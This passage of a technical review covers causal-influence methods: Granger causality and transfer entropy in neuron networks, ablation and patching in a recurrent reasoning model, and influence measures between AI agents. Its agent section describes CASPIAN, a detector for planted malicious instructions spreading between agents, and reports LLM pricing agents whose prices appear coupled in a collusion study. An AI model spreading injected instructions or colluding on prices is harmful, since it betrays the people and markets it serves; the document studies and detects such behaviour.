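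In the model neurons they simulated, a response weakens in proportion to frequency to the power 1.5. Going up tenfold in frequency therefore shrinks the contribution of a direct connection about 32 times and that of a two-step path about 1,000 times. At high enough frequencies only the direct connections are left, and the correlation between neurons i and j takes a simple form:

$$C_{ij} \simeq V_{ij}\,C_{jj} + C_{ii}\,V_{ji}^{*}$$

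$C_{ij}$ is the correlation between the two neurons at a given frequency, and $C_{ii}$ and $C_{jj}$ describe how each varies on its own. $V_{ij}$ is the effective connection from j to i, which is the weight multiplied by the receiving neuron's responsiveness. The star marks a complex conjugate, which amounts to reversing time. The equation has two unknowns, but the two directions can be separated because signals take time to travel, so j's effect on i shows up after j fires and i's effect on j shows up before.

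An unrecorded neuron that drives both i and j also acts on the pair through two connections, so its contribution fades along with the other indirect ones. Conditioning cannot remove the effect of an unrecorded neuron.

Wakhloo and Mizera tested the method on 1,000 simulated neurons, each receiving input from about 100 others. A neuron in such a network has about ten two-step paths to any other neuron, but connects directly to only about one in ten. They analysed recordings of only 200 of the neurons. The correlation between true and reconstructed connection strengths was 0.86 for excitatory connections and 0.99 for inhibitory ones, which were four times as strong on average. These correlations measure agreement in strength, so they cannot be compared directly with the hit rates and precision of Barjuan and colleagues.

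Some of the method's settings were chosen by testing predictions on held-out stretches of the recording, which requires no knowledge of the wiring. But the recording lasted 5.6 hours, about 100 times as long as each of the simulated cultures, and reaching the high frequencies required a time resolution of half a millisecond. The theory also assumes a steady state in which neurons do not fire in step and any collective pattern of activity is stable. Wakhloo and Mizera note that the same network can meet this condition with one set of inputs and violate it with another. The theory does not cover rhythms and bursts like those in the crab circuit and the synchronised cultures.

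### Lesions as the standard

All of these tests compare the inferred arrows with the wiring, but a complete wiring diagram includes parts that don't affect the task. When Tehrani-Saleh and Adami removed gates one at a time from their evolved networks, an average of 5.2 out of 7.9 gates proved essential to motion detection and 7.1 out of 9.1 to sound localisation. Removing any one of the others caused no loss of performance.

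In *Causal connectivity of evolved neural networks during behavior*, Anil Seth compared GC with the effects of damage in networks that keep a simulated head and eyes on a target. He fitted one autoregressive model with four lags to 32 variables, which takes 4,096 weights, and it accounted for about 90% of the variance. Networks evolved for richer behaviour had more GC arrows and a stronger flow from sensors to motors than networks evolved for simpler behaviour. Seth reports that the analysis could predict how damage would affect a network's function.

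For someone who wants to repair or control a system, predicting the effects of lesions is a more useful standard than recovering the wiring. An analysis could predict those effects well while getting many individual connections wrong. However, the results depend on which lesions are tested, because removing one part at a time can miss redundant influence.

### What this means for trained modules

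Some of the conditions that spoiled recovery in these tests are easy to avoid in a trained network, where complete logs are available. In an ordinary recurrent network, a direct influence takes one step and an indirect one takes at least two. This makes them easier to tell apart than in a recording averaged over 50 milliseconds. A rhythm from a fixed update schedule, such as the slow module's change at every fourth step, is the same in every run, so subtracting the average trajectory removes it. The crab's rhythm comes from the neurons themselves and varies between animals.

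The activity needs more attention. It makes sense to include hard puzzles, analyse solved and unsolved ones both separately and together, and concentrate on the early steps of a run, before the hidden states settle.

Wiring is also a poor test of an analysis when every unit connects to every other, because any arrow would be correct and even random arrows would have 100% precision. A better test is to build two modules of the same size, connected in only one direction, train them on the same task, and run the whole analysis on them. Arrows in the unconnected direction are false alarms, and their size shows how large GC or TE must be in the real network to count as evidence of influence.

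## Intervening on the recurrent modules of a trained model

Anyone with a trained network can change one module's state mid-run and see what happens, instead of inferring influence from recordings. Several groups have done this to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, so it is a good test case for comparing interventions with a Granger analysis.

### What the equations already settle

The version that Wang and colleagues released in June 2025 repeats this cycle:

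$$z_L \leftarrow f_L(z_L,\ z_H + \tilde{x}) \ \text{ twice, then } \ z_H \leftarrow f_H(z_H,\ z_L) \ \text{ once}$$

The arrow means the result replaces the old state. A segment has two cycles and a full run has 16 segments, so the fast state $z_L$ changes 64 times and the slow state $z_H$ 32 times. Each state holds 512 numbers for every cell of the grid, or 41,472 for a Sudoku.

The puzzle $\tilde{x}$ appears in the equation for the fast module's update but not in the slow module's, and the slow state starts from the same fixed values for every puzzle. Any information about the puzzle in the slow state must therefore have come through the fast module. The network takes its answer from the slow state, and *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) reports that it solves 55% of a set of extremely hard Sudokus. The fast module must therefore have a large causal effect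 on the slow one.

The equations don't determine how strongly the slow module influences the fast one. The fast module receives the puzzle directly, so training could have made it nearly insensitive to the slow state, and an experiment is needed to find out whether it did.

### Three ways to change a state

Ablation replaces a state with something neutral. The experimenter runs the network up to a chosen segment, overwrites the slow state with zeros, continues the run and compares the answer with an undisturbed run's. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning to a network, and consider the average state over many inputs a slightly more principled replacement. An experimenter can also freeze a module by stopping its updates from some segment on, so that it keeps an old state from the same puzzle.

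Noise injection adds random numbers to a state. Its effect depends on the direction of the noise as well as the amount, since a network can often recover from a small disturbance. In *When Recursive Models Finish Computing*, Krishna, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a successor that also keeps a slow and a fast state but updates both with the same network, for 512 steps. On puzzles it had solved early, a small disturbance in the direction the state was already moving typically shrank to a quarter of its size in one step. In the most sensitive direction, it could grow about 27-fold. The combined state has roughly 100,000 dimensions, so a random direction is very unlikely to lie close to the sensitive one, and random noise can make a network look sturdier than it is.

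Activation patching copies a state from one run into another:

1. Run the network on one puzzle, the donor, and save its slow state after a chosen segment.
2. Run the network on a second puzzle up to the same point.
3. Overwrite the slow state with the saved one.
4. Let the run finish, and compare the answer with the undisturbed answers to both puzzles.

The choice of donor run determines which components the test can detect. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a language model completes "The Colosseum is in". A donor run on "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while one on the Italian translation locates those that deal with the language.

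### Total effects and single paths

Overwriting a state affects every component that depends on it, directly or through other components. Suppose component B computes 2A from a state A, and component C computes 3A − B. When A is 1, B is 2 and C is 1. Setting A to 0 also brings B to 0, so C falls from 1 to 0, a total effect of −1.

To measure the direct path, the experimenter sets A to 0 only in C's input and keeps B at 2. C then falls to −2, a change of −3. The path through B contributes +2. This method, called path patching, lets a change reach only one chosen reader. The path effects add up to the total here because the system is linear, but they may not in a neural network.

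In the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, the slow state affects its own next value directly and also through the fast module. To measure how much the slow module affects the fast one, an experimenter could give an altered slow state to the fast module $f_L$ only, let the slow module $f_H$ read the original, and record how far the fast state moves. The main published experiments on this network replace a whole state and score the final answer, so they measure total effects on the answer rather than how much one module affects the other.

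### Gates that hide an effect

An intervention can also miss an effect whose sign depends on another input. Flipping one input x of an XOR gate always flips its output z. But if the other input y is a fair coin, the average effect on z of setting x to 1 rather than 0 is zero, because the effect is +1 when y is 0 and −1 when y is 1. An experimenter can avoid this by comparing each run with its own undisturbed version and averaging the absolute changes, which gives 1 when x is flipped in the XOR gate.

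An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. When both inputs are on, removing either changes nothing, although removing both turns the output off. An AND gate has the opposite problem:

| Intervention | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Both inputs are 1, switch one to 0 | Output changes | No change |
| Both inputs are 0, switch one to 1 | No change | Output changes |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend choosing the direction of patching with this in mind. According to *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), most methods for tracing circuits replace good states with corrupted ones, as in the first row, and so cannot fully recover OR gates.

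Successive steps of a recurrent network can behave like the inputs of an OR gate. If a module can rebuild its state from the puzzle and the other module, erasing that state at a single step does little harm even when the network relies on it.

### States the network never meets

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses simple geometry to show how patching can create unnatural states. Suppose a network's natural states all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and include (1, 0) and (0, 1). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and therefore unnatural. Grant and colleagues also found that three common kinds of intervention push the states of real language models away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference.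 But an unnatural state can activate a path that the network never uses on real inputs, and the experiment may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

To test for this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden paths in four language models. The paths were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had relied on them. One test used an optimised search to find a direction in the state that switches a pronoun between "he" and "she". When the planted paths were of the more visible kinds, 81% to 100% of the search's successes depended mainly on them. Measuring how unusual the altered state was did not help identify the misleading successes on this task, because they tended to be closer to natural states than the other successes.

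The results for unmodified networks were less concerning. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on individual units leaving their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, that share reached about 30% on a grammar task when Liu and Chen excluded the most likely location of the real signal from the search. These figures may be too low because Liu and Chen's check can miss paths in which every unit stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual.

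Zeroing a state is more drastic than replacing it with one copied from another run. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model normalises the output of each layer, so its states are practically never all zero. A copied state is one the network produced, but for a different puzzle.

### Parts that compensate

Some components of language models appear to take over when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that such backups compensate for about 70% of what is lost, so an ablation would reveal only the remaining 30%.

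*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) offers an explanation in which no component takes over. Component B in the example above always subtracts from C. Removing A removes the subtraction too, so C falls by 1 instead of 3, and B seems to have taken over.

Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models as they judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the verdict. The researchers gradually shifted the signal in these neurons from its natural value to its opposite and measured how the contributions of 81 later components changed. Of these, 68 had a reliable straight-line response, with 52 opposing the signal and 16 reinforcing it. The contribution of a true backup would instead stay flat until the damage reached some level and then rise. The researchers had selected components whose outputs involve words for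 truth or falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in these models.

A single deletion gives only one point on such a line. For a recurrent module, an experimenter could get more points by mixing its state with a donor's in several proportions.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures compensation by removing a part twice, once with the suspected backup free to respond and once with it frozen. In the example, removing A leaves C at 0, and freezing B as well leaves C at −2, so B's compensation is 2. The result also depends on how much the experimenter cuts. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026), removing a group of a language model's attention heads (components that move information between words) made the backup heads contribute more, but cutting only the direct path from that group to the backups did not.

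*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) looks for several results that agree. Patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should hold on new examples.

### Where the solution sits

Rodrigues and Kang applied ablation and patching to the released Sudoku and maze networks and let every run continue for all 16 segments. Without intervention, the networks got about 80% of Sudoku cells right and found valid paths through about 93% of mazes. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

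| Intervention | Sudoku, correct cells | Mazes, valid paths |
|---|---|---|
| Slow state set to zero at every segment | −19.3 | −32.5 |
| Fast state set to zero at every segment | −19.3 | −8.5 |
| Slow state set to zero at the last segment only | −26.0 | −38.5 |
| Fast state set to zero at any single segment | −1.0 at most | −4.5 at most |
| Slow state from another puzzle, last segment | −66.7 | −26 |
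| Fast state from another puzzle | −0.1 at the last segment | −43 to −56 from step 4 on |

On Sudoku, replacing the slow state with one from another puzzle left only 11.6% of cells correct, about what random digits would give. The answer also shifted towards the donor puzzle and overwrote some of the printed digits. Replacing the fast state in the same way made almost no difference. This is good evidence that the slow state holds the developing solution. Copying a later slow state into an earlier point of the same run raised accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the solution also improves gradually.

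Zeroing the fast state at every segment reduced Sudoku accuracy as much as zeroing the slow state, but it removed only the fast module's memory between segments, not the module itself. Under the model's equations, if the fast state had been zero whenever the slow module read it, the slow state would have contained no information about the puzzle, and accuracy would have been close to chance. Accuracy was 62.5%, so the fast module must have rebuilt its state before the slow module read it. A single-pass Transformer reached 60% to 62% in the same study, so both ablations may mainly undo the gains from repeated refinement.

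Zeroing the slow state once, at the end, did more harm than zeroing it every time, possibly because after 15 normal segments the fast state is adapted to a slow state that is no longer there, a combination that never occurs in normal operation.

On mazes, erasing the fast state at one segment lowered the score by at most 4.5 points, but replacing it with another maze's fast state lowered it by 43 to 56. The network can apparently rebuild a missing state but cannot discard a wrong one. So the fast state carries the developing route, and the network uses it when it is present but can do without it for a segment.

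The measured effect of an intervention also depends on the score. Zeroing the slow state at every segment lowered the share of valid paths by 32.5 points but changed the share of correct maze cells by less than one point, because most cells are walls or floor that stay the same.

A state may also contain information that has no effect on the answer. Rodrigues and Kang trained linear classifiers to detect from the final states whether a Sudoku cell broke a rule, and the classifiers were right almost 90% of the time. But removing the direction a classifier used harmed the model's answers no more than removing a random direction.

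### How far a disturbance spreads

Wang and colleagues present the slow module as the planner, which suggests that its updates might act across the whole grid. *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning* tests this by adding noise to the state of a single cell and measuring how much of the resulting change stays nearby. Nearby means adjacent cells on a maze's path, the same 3×3 box in a Sudoku, or the same object in an ARC-AGI puzzle.

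| Task | Share of change that stays nearby (slow state) | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 37.3% | 2.6% |
| Sudoku | 37.4% | 11.1% |
| ARC-AGI | 61.9% | 38.4% |

In all three tasks, disturbances within the slow state stayed at least as local as those within the fast state. In mazes, the slow state carried them further over successive cycles. The slow module seems to reach broadly through many local updates rather than a single global one. These figures are shares of a change, so they don't measure how strongly one module affects the other.

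### Leaving a module out of training

Other researchers removed the slow module before training. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, a version with only an enlarged fast module performed about as well as the original and finished in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI tests, reports in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* that the hierarchy made little difference compared with a Transformer of similar size. The outer loop, which feeds the network's state back in for another round of refinement, mattered much more, especially during training.

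In TRM, a single state can be worse. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a version with one directly updated state exceeded 99% accuracy on its training puzzles but reached only 52.5% to 57.4% on new ones. It argues that the slow state acts as regularisation, helping the network generalise, because its updates are slow and delayed. If so, the slow state contributes partly during training, and interventions on a trained network cannot measure that part.

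### A Granger test for the two modules

No published study appears to have applied Granger causality (GC) or transfer entropy to these two modules. The closest work is the test by Pakman and colleagues on a simulated network with one-way connections and chaotic activity that kept producing new variation. The design below is a proposal, without results.

Let $H_k$ be the slow state after cycle k and $L_k$ the fast state at the end of that cycle. The test needs two comparisons:

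| Direction | Restricted model | Full model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow to fast | $L_k$ from $L_{k-1}$ | $L_k$ from $L_{k-1}$ and $H_{k-1}$ |
| Fast to slow | $H_k$ from $H_{k-1}$ | $H_k$ from $H_{k-1}$ and $L_k$ |

$L_k$ counts as part of the past because the network computes it before $H_k$. The researcher would run several thousand puzzles with early stopping turned off, compress the states, fit separate regressions at each cycle and compare their errors on new puzzles.

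Counting time in cycles avoids the stretches in which the slow state is constant, but it makes the comparisons unequal, because two fast updates separate $H_{k-1}$ from $L_k$ and one slow update separates $L_k$ from $H_k$. This alone could make the two values of F differ.

Rodrigues and Kang found that the slow state converged when the model solved a Sudoku, with its change from one segment to the next falling from about 3.0 to 0.09, but kept oscillating when the model failed. A regression on late cycles would therefore mostly describe failures. Convergence does not always mean success, since Ren and Liu found runs that settled on wrong answers.

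Krishna and colleagues dealt with convergence in TRM by aligning runs on the step at which each puzzle was first solved. For puzzles that took more than 16 steps, the relative change in the slow state jumped from 0.24 one step before the solution to 0.88 at the solution, then dropped sharply. A Granger causality test might therefore have the most variation to explain around that step. But this alignment selects runs by a later outcome, which can itself create correlations, so researchers should repeat the test at fixed cycles.

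Runs are also short, especially on mazes. The share of valid paths rose from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second, then levelled off near 93%. Most of the useful change happens within about four cycles. Using more mazes gives each regression more data but does not add cycles to a run.

The hardest obstacle is that all the variation comes from the puzzles and none from the network itself, so F can be infinite or undefined, as in any noiseless system.

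A toy version of the first cycle shows the problem. Let x be the puzzle, with variance 1, and let L = x and H = 0.5L. If the models don't include x as a predictor, the restricted model for H has an error variance of 0.25 and the full model has an error variance of zero, so F is infinite. If they do include x, neither model makes any error, and F is undefined because it requires dividing zero by zero.

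Adding separate noise to each module solves this. Now L = x + η and H = 0.5L + ξ, where η and ξ are independent noise terms of variance v. Predicting H from x alone gives an error variance of 1.25v, and predicting it from both x and L gives v. F is therefore ln 1.25 ≈ 0.22, however small v is. But if η has four times the variance of ξ, F rises to ln 2 ≈ 0.69, although L affects H as before. The experimenter's choice of noise partly determines the size of F.

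The experimenter generated the noise η and can record it, so regressing H on η gives the effect of L on H. H rises by 0.5 for each unit of noise in L, whatever the variances. This is a randomised experiment, and it measures effects better than F does. To measure the effect in the other direction, the experimenter can add noise to the slow state and measure the fast one.

The noise must be weak enough to leave the network's accuracy unchanged, and the experimenter should measure the response within a cycle or two, before the disturbed run no longer resembles the original. In one version of TRM, Krishna and colleagues added a disturbance one ten-thousandth the size of the state to runs that had not yet reached a solution. Even in a random direction, the disturbance grew until it was as large as the state itself.

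## Estimating influence between AI agents from their records

The modules of a recurrent network pass each other vectors at fixed steps, whereas agents exchange text, prices, files and tool results, often at irregular times. Before calculating Granger causality (GC) or transfer entropy (TE) between agents, researchers must define a time step and turn each message or action into numbers or probabilities.

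### From a log to a time series

In a debate where all agents answer at once and then read one another's answers, the natural time step is the round. An answer in round 3 can depend on the others' answers from round 2 but not on those from round 3. In a chat where agents take turns, the second speaker has already read the first speaker's message from the same round, so the two messages need different step numbers, as with the slow and fast modules.

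When agents work at their own pace, the analyst needs to know when each one read what. Suppose A posts at 10:00, B posts at 10:10, and B first opens A's post at 10:30. A's post came first but cannot have affected B's. Logs often lack reading times. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that logs usually include each agent's inputs, outputs and running conditions, but record interactions between agents less consistently.

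Prices and bids are already numbers, and a choice between options is a category. Analysts commonly handle text in three ways. They can use a language model to convert each text into an embedding, a vector that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They can score the text on one property, such as how positive it sounds. Or they can keep the words and have a language model estimate how probable they were.

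Agents also produce short records. A 20-turn conversation between two agents contains ten messages from each. If the analyst reduces each embedding to ten components, a model with one lag needs 20 weights per component, but the conversation has only nine transitions to fit them. Pooling many conversations helps if they resemble one another. Using a pretrained language model avoids the fitting.

### How much one speaker's words predict another's

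In *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, Goodall, Luppi and Mediano do this with a measure they call semantic transfer entropy:

$$\mathrm{STE}_{Y\to X} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(X_t\mid X^-,Y^-,Z^-) - \log_2 p(X_t\mid X^-,Z^-)\right]$$

Here $X_t$ is the target's next message, and $X^-$, $Y^-$ and $Z^-$ are the earlier messages of the target, the source and everyone else. The probabilities come mainly from LLaMA 3.2-3B, a small language model that predicts the next message from the conversation, one token (a word or part of one) at a time. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.5 with the source's messages and 0.25 without them, those messages contribute log₂(0.5/0.25) = 1 bit. Averaging over tokens gives a result in bits per token.

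Deleting the source's messages would shift the position of everything after them and change how the model represents it. The method therefore leaves the text in place and blocks attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens, from the target's next message to the source's messages. All other attention links stay open, so the model still uses the source's messages when it processes the target's earlier ones. Some information about the source can reach the prediction that way, which would make the measured influence too small.

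They applied it to 300 conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity. They used a window of 16 turns, chosen by comparing the real conversations with versions with the posts shuffled. Semantic TE from persuader to persuadee averaged 1.70 bits per token, against 0.05 in the other direction. A gain of 1.70 bits makes each token of the reply about three times as probable.

Semantic TE does not measure persuasion. A question helps predict its answer whether or not anyone's mind changes, and a scripted persuader's messages depend little on the other person's replies. Semantic TE was lower in conversations where the persuader told personal stories, but Goodall and colleagues caution that this does not mean such stories are less persuasive. They found the donation records unsuitable for a correlation analysis because 61% showed no change. A high value also does not mean that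 a conversation was good. In recorded therapy sessions, semantic TE from therapist to client averaged 1.62 in the 23 low-quality sessions and 0.76 in the 110 high-quality ones, a difference they attribute to therapists steering the client.

The text of a dialogue alone is weak evidence that one agent influenced another, as a test by Goodall and colleagues shows. They had GPT-5-nano produce 3,000 dialogues of 20 turns between characters who were either flexible or rigid thinkers. Flexible speakers had a semantic TE of 0.52 on the other character, and rigid speakers 0.46. Flexible speakers also scored higher when two other models were used for the estimates. However, GPT-5-nano wrote each dialogue in full from a single prompt that specified both characters. No two agents exchanged anything, so the difference reflects how the model writes such characters. Goodall and colleagues present the test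 only as a check on the measure's sensitivity.

### A score for every pair and every channel

Agents also affect each other without exchanging messages, for example when one saves a file that another later opens. In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) estimate influence separately for four channels: messages, shared memory, tools, and execution (running time, token use and errors). They aim to catch attacks in which a malicious instruction planted in one agent spreads to the others.

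CASPIAN first converts the logs into events, each with a source, a target, a channel and a vector that describes the content. A message to a group becomes one event for every agent able to read it. For each target and channel, it keeps a running average of past vectors in which recent turns count for more. At each turn, it predicts the target's current vector from that average, takes what the prediction missed, and scores how strongly the source's vector is related to the remainder:

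$$a_{ij}^{(c)}(t) = I\left(u_{ij}^{(c)}(t);\ v_{ij}^{(c)}(t)\mid h_j^{(c)}(t-1)\right)$$

Here u and v are the source's and target's vectors on channel c, and h is the target's running average. To run quickly, CASPIAN converts the values to ranks and treats them as Gaussian, so it only has to track covariances. It adds less than 1% to the running time.

This score differs from ordinary conditional TE in two ways that affect how to read the arrows. First, both vectors come from the same turn, so the score cannot show which came first, and the direction depends largely on which agents the log lists as sender and receiver. Second, the score conditions on the target's own history but not on the other agents. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that conditioning on the target's history reduces false influence from shared prompts. That should hold when a prompt's effects already show in the target's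 past, but not when a new instruction reaches two agents in the same turn. They use "causal" only to mean prediction beyond the target's history.

The evaluation of CASPIAN used 727 scenarios, 558 of them attacks, in each of four agent frameworks. In AutoGen, CASPIAN caught 86.8% of attacks at a threshold that gave false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, while a language model judging the whole transcript caught 71.3%. Conditioning on the target's history improved detection. The probability that an attack ranked above a harmless run was 0.906 for the full system, 0.797 with mutual information that ignored the history, and 0.748 with plain similarity between vectors. Using messages alone gave 0.806, so the other channels also provide evidence.

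After an alarm, CASPIAN names three agents. The origin has the most outgoing influence, the amplifier has the highest ratio of outgoing to incoming influence, and the bridge has the highest product of the two. Here is how the rules work on invented totals for a team of three, leaving out a normalisation step:

| Agent | Outgoing | Incoming | Ratio | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 6 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
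| Coder | 4 | 5 | 0.8 | 20 |
| Reviewer | 1 | 5 | 0.2 | 5 |

The planner is both origin and amplifier, and the coder is the bridge. On one benchmark in AutoGen, the choice of origin was right in 86.0% of successful attacks, of amplifier in 80.7% and of bridge in 73.4%. The reported rate for getting all three right is 50.9%. In every setting that Venkatesh and colleagues report, this joint rate is within about 0.001 of the product of the separate rates. Either errors about the three roles were almost perfectly independent, or the joint rate was calculated by multiplying the separate rates instead of counting the attacks where all three choices were right.

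The origin label is reliable because the experimenters know where they planted the attack. The amplifier label is weaker evidence of influence. It goes to the agent whose outputs were reused by the most other agents, according to the logs, so correctly identifying that agent does not show that removing it would have stopped the spread.

### Fitting a weight for each peer

A simpler approach gives every agent a number for its opinion and estimates how much weight it puts on each of the others. In the DeGroot model, named after the statistician who proposed it, an agent's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

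$$x(t+1) = W\,x(t)$$

Each row of W contains the weights one agent gives to its own and other agents' opinions, and the weights in a row add up to 1. If agent A gives a weight of 0.5 to itself, 0.3 to B and 0.2 to C, and their current opinions are 1, 0 and −1, A's next opinion is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.3. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull back towards each agent's initial opinion.

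In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of a language model, each with a different initial stance, discuss an invented person for 20 rounds. They scored every message for sentiment and fitted W by least squares. The sum of squared errors under the DeGroot model ranged from 0.0087 for DeepSeek V3 to 1.1025 for Mistral Large, and they conclude that DeepSeek V3 agents follow the model almost perfectly.

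A small error can also mean that the agents soon agreed. Once all five have a score of 0.8, any weights that add up to 1 predict 0.8 for the next round. The error is then zero, and those rounds contain no information about who listens to whom. Only the rounds before agreement can reveal the weights, and there may be few such rounds.

The weights can also mislead even when they look precise. If a language model tends to drift towards mild approval whatever it reads, the fit will put weight on whichever peers were mildly approving from the start. And since no weight can be negative, the weights cannot show that an agent reacts against a peer. To run a Granger test with this model, a researcher would refit it without one peer and compare the errors on new conversations.

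### Influence without messages

Agents can become coupled without exchanging messages. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) describes a game in which ten agents each pick a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. No agent sees the others' guesses or knows how many others there are. After each round, all of them read the same feedback, "too high" or "too low".

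If all ten use the same strategy, they usually fail. Say the target is 187 and everyone repeatedly guesses the middle of the remaining range. They guess 25, 12, 18, 21 and 19, giving sums of 250, 120, 180, 210 and 190. From then on the group can only switch between 180 and 190. To hit 187, some agents have to guess higher than others.

Riedl ran 200 groups with each of three prompts: one was plain, one gave every agent a persona, and one added an instruction to think about what the others might do. For each pair of agents, he measured how much their current guesses reveal about both agents' next guesses, then used partial information decomposition to isolate the information available only from the two current guesses together. This quantity treats both agents alike, so it can reveal that they are coupled but not which one influences the other.

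He compared the result with what remained after shuffling the order of rounds. To remove patterns that can arise without coordination, he used two further controls, subtracting each agent's linear trend over time in one and the behaviour of simulated agents that follow the halving strategy regardless of anyone else in the other. The table gives p-values for joint information above the shuffled level, with guesses sorted into three bins.

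| Prompt | Linear trend removed | Halving strategy removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Persona and "think about others" | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The two controls lead to opposite conclusions. Riedl relies on the right-hand column because that control removes what agents would do by following feedback independently, and he attributes the 0.991 to sparse data. But 0.025 is one of three results, and a Bonferroni correction would raise it to 0.075. Another of his measures gives firmer support. Under the "think about others" prompt, the current guesses of three agents helped predict the whole group's next error (p below 10⁻¹³), while under the other prompts they did not. Overall success rates did not differ significantly between the prompts.

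Sparse data are a problem here. Even with two bins, two current guesses and two next guesses can combine in 16 ways, so a 15-round game provides less than one observation per combination on average.

The feedback in this game carries real influence between agents, because one agent's higher guess can turn "too low" into "too high" and change what everyone does next. It is also a common driver, because all ten agents read it at the same moment. Conditioning on the feedback would therefore remove the real influence along with the false influence that the common driver creates.

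Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, encountered the same problem in a game where agents see only how many players cooperated in the last round. Transfer entropy (TE) detected 593 of the 600 links that run through this public number. Papadopoulos and Psannis caution that a test would score just as well if it only detected that two agents had seen the same number.

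### Agents that resemble each other

Papadopoulos and Psannis also tested simple learning programs that could not have influenced one another, because they were trained in separate runs and paired afterwards. They compared each TE value with 200 values computed after shuffling the source's actions. The test indicated influence in all 2,000 pairs from one game and in 99.95% of pairs from another.

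A shared trend caused the false alarms. All the programs began by choosing at random and became less random as training went on, so a source's action partly indicates how far training has progressed, and therefore what the target will do. Shuffling across the whole run removes that information, so the real series always seems more informative than the shuffled ones. Shuffling only within short blocks of training time reduced the false-alarm rates to 5.25% and 5.50%, close to the 5% the test allows, but the rate was still 9.80% in a game with four learners. Ignoring small TE values would not have solved the problem, because the median false TE was 0.0119 bit and some genuine links were weaker than that.

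Conversations also follow a common pattern of greetings, then arguments, then short agreement, so one conversation may predict another even if there was no contact between them.

Language agents often share much more than that. If two copies of one model summarise the same report without any contact, their summaries will use similar phrases, and reading the first will make the second easier to predict. Semantic TE from the first agent to the second would therefore be positive. Adding the report to the context would remove part of this false influence, but the copies would still share habits from training.

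A practical remedy is to build a baseline from pairs of agents that did not interact. The analyst runs the same agents with the same prompts and tasks several times, pairs agent A from one run with agent B from another at the same stage, and calculates the usual influence measure. Any apparent influence in these pairs comes from the shared model, prompt and task, so a pair that did interact has to score higher. This baseline misses shared causes specific to one run, such as a news item that both agents read.

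A feed is one such driver. Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, had groups of 12 agents post about policy questions for six rounds. Some groups saw only the topic, while in others each agent also saw five posts from the previous round, ranked by the agents' likes. The feed made the final posts slightly more alike in vocabulary, by 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1 for the four smaller models and 0.011 for the three larger ones. Because the study compared a ranked feed with no feed, it does not separate the effect of ranking from the effect of seeing any posts.

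A popular post influences all the agents who read it, so a pairwise analysis can wrongly infer that they influence one another. The remedy is to log what each agent saw, as Usman and Williamson did, and condition on it.

### Prices, and agents that act in anticipation

Prices suit a Granger test because they are numbers and can be recorded over hundreds of rounds. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) had three copies of a language model set prices for competing products over 300 rounds, and ran the test on all six directed pairs. With GPT-5, all six pairs were significant in five of six runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, only one pair was significant in the run they show in detail.

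That single arrow is weak evidence, because six tests at the 5% level have about a 26% chance of producing at least one false arrow if they are independent. The five missing arrows don't prove that the agents ignore each other, because prices that settle down are predictable from their own past, however closely the agents watch each other.

Lee and Park argue that hidden common drivers are less of a concern in their simulation than in real markets, because demand has no random shocks and they log everything that enters an agent's decision. This is a fair point about the market, but the agents' shared model and instructions remain possible common drivers. Their three-firm test also compares two price series at a time without conditioning on the third.

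Published Granger tests on prices that algorithms set in real markets seem to be scarce. The closest work uses other methods or does not single out algorithms. Abrantes Metz and Maloney (2022) used time-series analyses in *Competitive Dynamics of Online and Brick and Mortar Retail Prices* and found that online prices respond more to shop prices than shop prices do to online prices. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* reports that when online sellers adopted repricing tools, their prices fell by 16.93% and market prices fell by 9.67%.

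The recording interval matters in such markets. According to Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms*, the most sophisticated retailers can change prices within an hour, so daily data would often put a price change and the response to it on the same day. The UCLA Anderson Review describes a study with finer records, in which the order of moves was usually visible because in over 91% of the two-hour periods with a price change, only one retailer had moved.

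Knowing which agent acted first does not show who influences whom. Suppose two pricing agents receive the same daily demand signal. Agent A charges 10 plus yesterday's signal, and agent B, whose data arrive later, charges 10 plus the signal from two days ago. B's price then always equals A's price from the day before, even though neither agent influences the other.

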